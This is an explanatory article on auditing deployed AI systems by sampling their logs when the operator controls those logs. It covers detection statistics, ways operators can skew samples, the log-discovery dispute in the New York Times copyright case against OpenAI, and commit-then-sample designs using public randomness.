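# How to Sample the Logs of a Deployed AI System When the Operator Controls Them

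## What a sample of interactions can show, and where an operator can interfere

Auditing by sampling means judging a large set of records by reading a few of them closely. Accountants, election officials and factory inspectors have long done this, and the method also applies to AI systems in daily use, such as a chatbot or an agent that carries out tasks on someone's computer. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system. It usually keeps a log of what users asked for and what the system did. Each entry in the log is an interaction, such as an exchange with a chatbot or a task for an agent. The auditor is an outside party that reads some of these interactions for a regulator, a court, customers or the public. It looks for failures, which are interactions that break the standard the auditor is checking against. For example, a chatbot might give a wrong drug dose, or an agent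 might issue a refund without permission.

The auditor depends on the operator for the records, and the operator has a stake in the result. An auditor who reads 10,000 interactions drawn at random from a complete log and finds nothing wrong has learned something definite. The same result may mean very little if the operator influenced which interactions were drawn.

### Why outsiders check, and why they read so little

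The case for an outside check rests largely on incentives. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose third-party scrutiny of the companies with the most capable AI systems. They describe a structural conflict of interest, in which a developer judges whether its system is safe enough while competing to release it, and its safety staff come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. This is why they think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They add that developers who let assessors see non-public information can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

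Even a system that was tested before release needs to be examined in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment, because users adapt to the system and find purposes for it that nobody foresaw. Developers can also game a test they know about. One of the paper's examples is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted.

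An auditor can't read every interaction with a widely used AI system. OpenAI said that about 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week in autumn 2026, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*. Panto, a software vendor, cites an OpenAI paper that counted 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, when the service had 700 million weekly users. At that rate, a million messages arrive about every 34 seconds. If a careful reading takes five minutes, one person would need more than 800 hours to read 10,000 interactions. A second AI model could read much faster, but Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would audit that model. They also warn that automatic filtering, which a large audit needs to find the interactions within its scope, adds errors of its own.

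Privacy is another limit, because sampling logs means that a stranger reads what someone typed in private. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, treat this as an unsolved obstacle to outside access. They knew of no model provider that had made its interaction data, or even privacy-preserving metadata about it, widely available.

### The chance of finding a failure

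We assume for now that the operator is honest, the log is complete and the draw is fair. The population is the full list of interactions from which the auditor draws. It contains N interactions, of which k are failures, but the auditor does not know k. The auditor reads m interactions, chosen by simple random sampling without replacement, so no interaction comes up twice and every possible set of m interactions has the same chance of selection. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, ignoring order.

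The sample misses every failure when all m interactions come from the N − k sound ones. There are C(N−k, m) samples of that kind, out of C(N, m) samples in all. The ratio of the two is the chance of a miss, so the detection probability, the chance that the sample contains at least one failure, is

1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m).

These numbers are unwieldy for a large log, but a change of viewpoint gives a simpler form. Take the sample as fixed and imagine the failures landing in the log one after another. The first lands outside the sample with probability (N − m)/N, or 1 − m/N. For the second, N − 1 places remain and N − m − 1 of them lie outside the sample, so its chance of escape is a shade lower. The same goes for each later failure. If k is small beside N, these factors barely differ, and the detection probability is approximately

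1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest prove in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper written for election officials, that the simpler form never overstates the detection probability.

If a log of 1,000,000 interactions contains 100 failures, an auditor who reads 10,000 interactions, or 1% of the log, has a 0.99 chance of missing each failure. The probability of missing all 100 is about 0.99^100, or 0.37, so the probability of detecting at least one is about 0.63. The exact formula and this approximation agree to four decimal places. To raise the detection probability to 0.95, the auditor must read about 29,500 interactions, a number found by solving (1 − m/N)^100 = 0.05 for m. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives a shortcut for the 95% level, N(1 − e^(−3/k)), which yields roughly 29,550 when k = 100.

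The number of failures matters enormously, as the same calculation shows for other values of k in a log of this size.

| Failures in the log | Chance that 10,000 readings find at least one | Readings needed for a 0.95 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 950,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 3,000 |

Random sampling is therefore useful for finding common failures but not a single catastrophic event, which an auditor can expect to find only by reading nearly the whole log. The table also supports Aslam and colleagues' warning about laws that fix a flat sampling rate, such as California's 1% rule for election audits. By their rule of thumb, a 1% sample is large enough only if at least 300 of the items are bad.

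An auditor who wants to detect a given failure rate can keep the sample the same size as the log grows. If the log grows to 100 million interactions and the failure rate stays at one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 still finds at least one failure with probability 0.63. But if the number of failures stays at 100, that probability drops to about 0.01, so an auditor who wants to detect harm to a given number of victims needs a larger sample as traffic grows.

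Someone must also decide which k is worth detecting. In an election, the margin of victory determines how much tampering could have changed the outcome. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, the margin is 1% across 400 precincts, so a cheat would have had to corrupt at least ten precincts to change the result, and checking 103 precincts at random would detect this with 95% probability. A log of AI interactions has no such margin, so whoever designs the sample must judge how many failures are tolerable based on the harm they could do, and should do so before choosing the sample size.

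### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 of the million interactions and finds no failures. The log may still contain some. Let p be the share of failures in the log. A sample of m interactions contains no failures with probability of about (1 − p)^m, which falls to 0.05 when p is close to 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This result, known as the rule of three, gives an upper bound here of 3/10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 300 failures in the log.

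The 95% describes the sampling method. If the log held 300 or more failures, a random sample of this size would come back clean less than about 5% of the time. The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular log holds fewer than 300, since that probability would depend on what the auditor believed beforehand. Reporting "no failures" would also be wrong, because the log could hold 100 failures and a clean sample would still be unsurprising.

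*Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) gives comparable figures for paper ballots at the stricter confidence level of 99%. A sample of 1,000 ballots with no errors puts the error rate below 46 in 10,000, while an error-free sample of 500 only puts it below 92 in 10,000. A single error among the 1,000 raises the bound to about 66 in 10,000. Detecting very rare errors requires impractically large samples. At an error rate of two in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 ballots would still contain no errors 67% of the time.

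All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Aslam and colleagues state this assumption, which is fairly mild in elections because officials can compare a machine's count with the paper ballots. Even so, they report that machine counts and hand recounts in New Hampshire typically differed by 0.5% to 1.0%, enough to hide small manipulations. Judging an AI system's medical advice is harder. If reviewers notice only half of the failures they read, the detection probability in the example falls from 0.63 to about 0.39, and finding no failures in 10,000 readings supports an upper bound of about 600 failures instead of 300. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's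 false positives, while the developer answered that it met a different definition of fairness.

The calculation so far applies to a fixed log, a finished list of past interactions. The formula holds regardless of how the failures arose or where they appear in the log, even if the operator placed every one deliberately, because the only randomness in it comes from how the sample is drawn.

To infer from March's log that April's failure rate will stay below 3/10,000, the auditor must also assume that the same unchanging process produces both months' interactions. The usual assumption is that interactions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like rolls of the same die, each unaffected by the rolls before it. There is little reason to expect this of deployed AI systems. Reuel and colleagues point out that a product such as ChatGPT combines several models and filters that change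 throughout its life. Users change too, and the operator may change its behaviour in response to the audit, which invalidates many of the usual error bounds. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a finding that was accurate when made can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit reports to state the conditions under which each finding lapses.

### Five points of interference

The example assumed an honest operator. An operator that would prefer a clean report can interfere at five points: the recording itself, the list of records that serves as the population, the draw, the handover of the sampled records, and the system's behaviour once the operator knows of the check.

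Recording comes first because a sample cannot include an interaction that was never recorded. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires both the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Each organisation must decide for itself whether its use is high-risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct what an AI agent did, but it also leaves the deployer to configure the logging.

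Default settings already leave large gaps in the logs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers offer on running systems, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its programming interface for 30 days unless the law requires longer. An auditor who arrives in mid-March may find nothing from January. On Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for running models, the logs that record access to data are off until a customer turns them on. Google's standard abuse monitoring there keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. Flagged prompts are useful for investigating abuse, but a sample drawn from them leaves out whatever the classifier missed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that operators document their logging practice and retention policy, which would at least let an auditor see where the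 gaps are.

Someone then compiles the population from the stored records, and an operator can leave out a product line, a group of business customers, or conversations that users deleted. Some exclusions have good reasons, but they affect the arithmetic in the same way as those that don't. If the list omits 50 of the 100 failures, the detection probability for 10,000 readings falls from 0.63 to about 0.39. If it omits all 100, the sample will contain no failures, and the auditor's upper bound will be valid only for the incomplete list. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces part of the problem to treating ordinary logs as audit evidence. Engineers write logs to find faults in software. An audit record has to be complete by construction and reveal any later alteration, and a log doesn't gain these properties when someone attaches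 a compliance label to it.

Even with a complete list, an operator that draws the sample in private can redraw it several times and show only the most favourable result. Cryptographers call this grinding. A random sample of 10,000 from the example log has a 0.37 probability of containing no failures, so an operator that already knows where its failures are needs fewer than three attempts on average to get such a sample. The sample it presents did come from a random number generator, and no one could detect the earlier attempts from the 10,000 records.

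The operator can interfere with even less effort when handing over the sample. In the example, the sample contains one failure on average, so the operator may need to edit, black out or claim to have lost only one record in 10,000. Legitimate redaction for privacy makes such a change hard to spot.

One defence against alteration is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives an entirely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody has a practical way to produce a second file with the same string. Reuel and colleagues discuss using hashes in computing hardware, where a chip would return a hash of its inputs and outputs so that the owner could keep both private and still prove later what they were.

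A commitment builds on the same idea. The operator combines each record with a secret random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a short record and testing the guess against the hash. When the auditor later asks for a record, the operator reveals it together with its random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. A commitment therefore fixes data without revealing them and makes any later change detectable. It doesn't detect changes the operator made to a record before publishing the hash.

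An operator can also change the system while leaving every record untouched. If it knows that the audit covers March, it can tighten its filters or route difficult requests to a more careful model for the month, then undo the change in April. The log would be complete, the draw fair and the bound correct for March, but the bound would not cover April's users. Reuel and colleagues list it as an open question how to verify that the public is using the version that passed an audit.

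Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much operator interference they can rule out. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level, and the researchers consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

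### Who should choose the interactions

There are four competing ways to choose the interactions an auditor examines. The operator can choose them itself, arguing that it knows its own records and has to protect its users' privacy. It can instead commit to the whole log before a public random value that neither side controls determines which entries the auditor reads. The auditor can bypass the log and send the system test requests that the operator cannot tell from ordinary use. Or the auditor can read the entries where failures seem likely. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with algorithms that call on a human expert as rarely as they can while keeping the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit.

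## Letting the operator choose, and the court dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The simplest design lets the operator pick the interactions. OpenAI has defended this design in a lawsuit that began in December 2023, when The New York Times accused the company of copying millions of its articles to train ChatGPT. Other publishers, including the Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting, brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan is hearing the cases together. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT repeats their articles to its users. OpenAI's logs contain the evidence of how often ChatGPT does this, and the two sides have argued since 2024 over which logs the publishers may read. In this dispute, OpenAI is the operator, the publishers act as the auditor, and a failure is a conversation in which ChatGPT reproduces an article.

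### The case for operator selection

OpenAI's main argument is privacy. In a memorandum of December 10, OpenAI (2025) describes people who use ChatGPT to draft a letter to a partner, ask about their immigration status or manage their money. These people have no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, since a medical history or a trading strategy is still private without a name on it. Names can sometimes be recovered, too. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. An operator that searches its own records and hands over only the relevant ones exposes far fewer people.

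OpenAI can also point to its own practice in a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. It removed identifying details from a million messages and had software classify them, so that no member of the research team read them.

The operator also knows how its records are stored. OpenAI compresses conversations before it moves them to long-term storage, leaving only a little metadata, such as the date, searchable. The company says it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions The New York Times. An outsider would have trouble reading the decompressed conversations. The publishers say OpenAI told them in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

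Finally, a targeted search takes little effort when the relevant records are rare. In an earlier objection, filed in November, OpenAI (2025) cites the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations relate to their claims. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, and a computer can search for them without anyone reading the rest.

These are good reasons for the operator to decompress the files, mask the names and run the searches, but weaker reasons for letting it choose the records, because it could do the same work on records that someone else had chosen. Its expertise also gives it an advantage in any argument about feasibility. If it says that a search would take months, an outsider has little basis for disputing the estimate.

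### A subset that looks representative

An operator that releases a selection of its logs will usually say it is representative, and an outsider might try to check this by comparing the selection with what is known about the whole. Kazuto Fukuchi, Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) how poorly this check can work. They imagined a decision-maker, such as a lender, that treats two groups unequally and publishes part of its records as proof that it treats them alike.

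The lender first decides how many approved and rejected applicants from each group to include in the published set so that the groups' approval rates are equal. Many subsets meet those quotas, so the lender searches for the one whose other columns, such as age and income, most resemble the full data. Fukuchi and colleagues measured resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of data points into another. They recast the search as a minimum-cost flow problem, the standard problem of shipping goods through a network at the lowest cost, which fast algorithms can solve.

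For the detector, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. They tried the method on synthetic data and two real datasets, one of them the COMPAS records on reoffending. The fraud was hard to detect, and much harder than when the lender filled its quotas at random.

When failures are rare, an operator doesn't need the optimisation. If 1% of the interactions in a log are failures, an honest random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100. To show only 20, the operator replaces the other 80 with sound interactions. This can move the cumulative distribution of any other column, such as length or date, by at most 0.8 percentage points. Even if the auditor knows that column for the entire log, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level detects only gaps above about 1.4 points. The doctored sample will normally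 pass, however carelessly the operator chose the replacements.

The auditor would do better to read a small random sample from the same log. In 1,000 interactions, the auditor would expect about ten failures, whereas the operator's published rate implies two. A larger or more elaborate test of the operator's selection can't replace this sample, because the test can examine only the columns that both sides can see, and the operator chose the records using a column that the auditor can't see.

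### Who selects under existing rules

Financial auditors design and select the sample themselves rather than letting the client choose. In the United States they follow AS 2315, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit sampling, under which every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. Under a companion standard, AS 1105, auditors test whether the information a company supplies is accurate and complete before they rely on it.

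The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data. The EU's AI Act gives outsiders less access. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic recording of events, and Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain the logs on a reasoned request. Neither article gives a private auditor a right to draw a sample.

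American lawsuits have no standing rule about who selects the sample. The parties negotiate it, and a judge decides whatever they can't agree on. In the ChatGPT case, this process has produced a detailed public record of how an operator and its examiners fight over which logs to sample from, how to draw the sample and how to hand it over.

### The conversations that users deleted

The first dispute was over the population. In January 2025, the publishers told the court that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT logs they might need. Some users delete their conversations, and others use Temporary Chat, a mode for conversations they don't want ChatGPT to keep. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, initially refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But on May 13, Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed the company to preserve and set aside all the output logs it would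 otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. This is true if deleted conversations resemble the ones that remain. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 16 identified that assumption and recalled a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many people did so, users would be deleting failures at a higher rate than other conversations. A random sample of what remained would then understate the failure rate, however large it was.

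Wang invited proposals for testing whether the deleted logs differed. OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), a June draft, set out a comparison of two random samples of five million rows each, all from American users between April 14 and May 14, 2025. OpenAI would draw the test sample from all conversations in that period, and the control sample only from conversations that users had neither deleted nor held in Temporary Chat. It would then search the prompts in both samples for the publications' names and web domains and for the word "paywall", and give the publishers a table of counts. If the counts showed no material difference, the preservation order would end.

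OpenAI would have drawn the samples, run the searches and reported the totals. The design was also statistically weak because the test sample mixed deleted conversations with kept ones, which diluted any difference between them. Suppose users had deleted 10% of conversations, and these contained hits at twice the rate of the rest. The test sample's hit rate would then be only 1.1 times the control's. If hits were as common as the publishers' higher estimate for relevant conversations, 60 per million, the test sample would contain about 330 hits and the control about 300. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 25, so a gap of 30 could easily be chance. A sample of five million drawn only from the deleted conversations would have contained about 600 hits, a difference from the control too large to attribute to chance.

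Publication names may be much more common in prompts than copied articles are in answers. At one hit per thousand rows, the diluted design would have worked, because it would have given about 5,500 hits against 5,000, and chance alone typically produces a difference of only about 100. But the search covered only the prompts. If a user pasted the opening lines of an article and asked ChatGPT to continue, the search would miss the conversation unless the prompt also named the publication.

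OpenAI did carry out a comparison. The publishers describe it in a motion they filed in July 2026, but the result is blacked out in the public copy. OpenAI says on its website that it has since restored users' control over their private chats.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

Meanwhile, the two sides were negotiating the size of the main sample. On May 20, 2025, the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. In June, OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but later accepted OpenAI's figure. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the publishers said they would keep asking for more. According to the court, the 20 million conversations were less than 0.05% of all the logs.

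A small share of the logs can still give a precise answer. OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, a textbook rule for sample sizes, which a California court had used in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by music publishers against the developer of Claude. The formula is

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²,

where n is the number of records to read, p is the expected share of records with the feature, e is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margin must be small compared with p, or the estimate is useless. For a rare feature it is therefore natural to express the margin as a percentage of p, which gives approximately 1.96/√(np). The table applies this to the sizes in dispute and to the five million records in *Concord*, using the lower and upper ends of the publishers' estimate of how many conversations relate to their claims.

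| Sample size | Margin if 10 per million are relevant | Margin if 60 per million are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | ±28% | ±11% |
| 20 million | ±14% | ±6% |
| 120 million | ±6% | ±2% |
| 1.4 billion | ±1.7% | ±0.7% |

A sample of 20 million conversations is ample for estimating a single overall rate. A larger sample would mainly have helped the publishers study parts of the traffic, such as conversations involving one newspaper's articles or those in which ChatGPT searched the web. The margins of error for these estimates don't include the error that arises when the sample is drawn from an incomplete list of conversations.

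In August 2025, according to OpenAI, the publishers sent it a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had chosen from a metadata list that OpenAI had given them months earlier. This was better than letting OpenAI choose, but OpenAI still controlled the metadata list and still had to retrieve every conversation the publishers chose. The metadata list covered conversations that OpenAI had retained from ordinary consumers, but not those from businesses that reach its models through its programming interface. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of those business logs.

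### Search matches or the whole sample

OpenAI began decompressing the chosen conversations and removing identifying details. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI replied that it had agreed only to search the sample for relevant material, and the publishers accused it of breaking its word.

On October 30 OpenAI filed a proposal that amounts to operator selection with negotiated criteria. OpenAI would search the logs using terms agreed on by the parties and n-gram matching, which finds strings of n consecutive words that a conversation shares with an article. It would hand over whatever matched. For everything else, the publishers would receive only the output of classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, so they could learn what people used ChatGPT for without reading the conversations.

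The publishers answered, in part, that between 14% and 24% of the logs were relevant to their case, because a study had classified that share of conversations as "Seeking Information". OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter of November 14 that asking how to poach an egg doesn't make a conversation relevant to a newspaper's copyright claim. OpenAI's argument was better on that point, but there was a stronger one for the publishers, and Wang relied on it when she ruled again in December. Part of OpenAI's defence is that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with news articles. Conversations without news content are evidence for that defence, so the publishers are entitled to examine them too. Similarly, an operator that reports a low failure rate is making a claim about the sound interactions as well as the failures, so an auditor who sees only the failures can't check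 the rate.

The publishers also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI pointed out that both sides had exchanged search terms throughout the case without trouble. The objection is stronger in a recurring audit, because an operator that has seen this year's search terms knows what the auditor will probably look for next year.

A search can also miss relevant conversations. N-gram matching finds copied text but not close paraphrases, and a keyword search finds only the keywords. To measure the misses, someone has to read a random sample of the conversations that the search rejected, which lawyers call an elusion test. Suppose the 20 million conversations contained 1,200 relevant ones and the search found half. The other 600 would make up about three in every 100,000 rejected conversations. By the rule of three, an examiner would have to read about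 100,000 of those conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one relevant one. That is a serious intrusion on privacy, but it affects 0.5% of the people exposed by producing the whole sample, assuming one conversation each. Neither side's main proposal combined a search with a random sample of the conversations it rejected.

On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She found in *Order* that OpenAI had not explained why two existing safeguards were inadequate: its removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with confidential material. She also found that OpenAI had used the *Concord* court's formula to argue for a smaller sample without giving a reason to ignore that court's later decision, which required Anthropic to produce its entire five-million-record sample.

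OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the California court never had to weigh the privacy of unwilling users. This distinction is fair, and it limits *Concord*'s value as a precedent. In a letter of November 12, the publishers dismissed the whole privacy argument as "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

On December 3 Wang refused to reconsider. She accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but found the remaining burden on users minimal, partly because the parties had already cut the material from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million. OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, with two further arguments. The Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's conversations with OpenAI's models, citing reporters' confidentiality, and OpenAI asked why ordinary users deserved less protection.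 OpenAI also cited a 2010 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations that had not first been limited to the relevant ones.

Stein upheld Wang's orders in an opinion on January 5, 2026 (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, docket entry 1021). He said the wiretap case was different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence. He concluded that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, the ABA Journal reports.

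Stein was reviewing only whether Wang had clearly erred or misapplied the law, which is a lenient standard. His opinion establishes that an American court may order an operator to produce a whole sample despite its privacy objections. Other judges remain free to decide differently, and the opinion doesn't settle whether full production is the best way to audit a chatbot.

### The sample that arrived

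OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, while its appeal to Stein was still pending. The account of what followed comes from the publishers' sanctions motion of July 9, 2026, which is one side's argument. The publishers say OpenAI had used an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion passages (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a more readable version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their own names and web addresses. If so, the redactions removed some of the words an examiner would search for.

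Their more serious allegation is that replacing some of the chosen conversations skewed the sample away from those in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. Their expert's figures on this are blacked out. Between August, when the publishers sent their list, and the delivery in December, continuing deletions removed over a million of the chosen conversations, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced a further 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample, though the two counts they give total roughly 1.7 million, which is closer to 9%.

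OpenAI might have an innocent explanation for every missing record, such as a user who deleted a conversation in September, but the design was still vulnerable to tampering. The publishers told OpenAI which conversations they wanted, then waited about four months to receive them while OpenAI kept the originals. An operator with something to hide could have used that time to find the damaging records among the chosen ones and report them as deleted. Copying all the chosen records into separate storage on the day the list arrived would have removed most of that opportunity, and the May preservation order was an attempt at something similar.

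In the motion, the publishers also dispute OpenAI's claims about feasibility. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, who gave five sworn statements for the company, declared that OpenAI had no means of searching a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to build one. The publishers questioned him under oath for the second time in April 2026, and by their account he acknowledged that OpenAI already had such tools. He also described collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. The larger collection dated from June 2023 or earlier. The publishers say OpenAI built these collections for an internal project, called Giraffe, on how often its models reproduce existing text.

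If the account is accurate, it undermines the argument that the operator should choose the sample because it knows its systems best. The publishers and the court accepted a sample of 20 million partly because OpenAI said a larger one would be too costly to prepare. OpenAI has disputed the importance of the collections. It told the court they were incomplete and unrepresentative, and contained nothing from outside the data the sample was drawn from.

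Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang had already ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million further logs in March 2026. That figure is the combined size of the two collections. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they can show what the system did without the filter. But according to the publishers, they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT drew on the web, so they are a poor replacement for the original sample. The publishers also say OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the larger collection had been available for them to inspect since April 2025.

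In March Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. The July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. It also asks the court to find that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying of the publishers' work, and to instruct the jury to accept that finding. Under the federal rules, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Such a remedy matters to auditors generally because it penalises the operator for a missing record even when nobody can recover its contents.

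OpenAI opposed the motion in August. It accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the exchange of evidence, according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company described the disputed conduct as routine for heavily contested litigation. On the other side, the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

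### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

OpenAI was still relying on the sample in October 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October 23 brief in which the company says its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI published this failure rate about its own system, but unlike most such figures, it has had some outside scrutiny, because the publishers' experts have the same conversations. According to OpenAI, they found similarly tiny rates.

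Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. If the sample were a fair random draw, the usual 95% interval would run from about 15 to 36 copies per 20 million. With traffic as heavy as ChatGPT's, even this low rate would produce many verbatim copies, about 12,000 in every ten billion conversations. The count excludes close paraphrase, which an auditor with a broader definition of failure would have to look for separately.

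The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose the publishers are right that they never received about 1.7 million of the conversations they chose, and that those conversations contained copies at ten times the rate of the others. The original list would then have yielded about 43 copies instead of 24, which is well outside the interval. At a hundred times the rate, it would have yielded about 230. No one can tell from the delivered sample which of these cases is true, because the evidence was in the conversations that OpenAI replaced.

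## A public random draw from a log fixed in advance

The publishers in the ChatGPT case chose their own sample, but OpenAI kept the originals for about four months between the choice and the delivery. A design that cryptographers call commit-then-sample closes that gap by letting neither side choose. The operator first publishes a commitment to its whole log, which fixes every record without revealing any. A public source then issues a random value that neither side could have predicted, and an agreed formula turns this value into a list of records. The operator must hand over those records, and anyone can rerun the formula to check that they are the right ones.

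The operator has to fix its log before the random value is known. Otherwise it could put records that show no problems in the positions the formula would pick. The design also partly addresses the privacy argument for operator selection, because outsiders read only the sampled records and learn nothing about the rest from the commitment. People whose conversations are drawn still lose some privacy.

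### From committee seats to a hash formula

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, chooses the ten voting members of its nominations committee by lottery. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) explains how to run the lottery so that nobody could reasonably accuse the administrator of favouritism. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, usually about 100, and names future sources of randomness, such as the winning numbers of a particular state lottery on a particular date.

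When the winning numbers come out, the administrator joins them into one string, adds a counter and hashes the result, which gives a very large number. Dividing it by the length of the list leaves a remainder, and the remainder plus one is the position of the first person selected. The administrator then removes that person from the list, raises the counter by one and repeats the calculation with the shorter list. In Eastlake's worked example, the first hash selects number 17 out of 25 volunteers. Anyone with the original list and the lottery results can repeat the whole calculation.

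Eastlake insists that the numbering of the list never change after publication. Removing a single name changes the length of the list and can replace everyone selected, so an administrator who already knew the lottery results could change the outcome by ruling on one volunteer whose eligibility was in doubt. Such volunteers therefore stay on the list. If one is drawn and turns out to be ineligible, the administrator skips that person and draws again.

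A log of private conversations can't be made public the way a list of volunteers can. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) combined random draws with commitments, which they compare to sealed envelopes. One of their examples is the lottery for the 50,000 permanent resident visas the United States awards each year. Applicants want their names kept confidential, and the software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same result. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the State Department publish commitments to its software and to the applications, then compute the whole lottery from one recorded random value, the seed, that the department could not control.

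They also warned that an official who controls the seed could keep redrawing. A machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few values an hour, but a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon, a public service that issues fresh random values on a schedule. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* gives a general recipe for using one. Whoever runs the draw publishes a statement S that describes the procedure exactly and names a future time. The beacon issues the value R at that time, and the seed is

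Z = Hash(S || R),

where || means joining two strings. The seed depends on S as well as R, so if S includes the commitment to a log, changing the log changes the seed. NIST notes that this protects both sides, because auditors can't bias the selection or face accusations of having done so, and the party under audit can't learn the selection in advance.

### How NoCherry draws a sample

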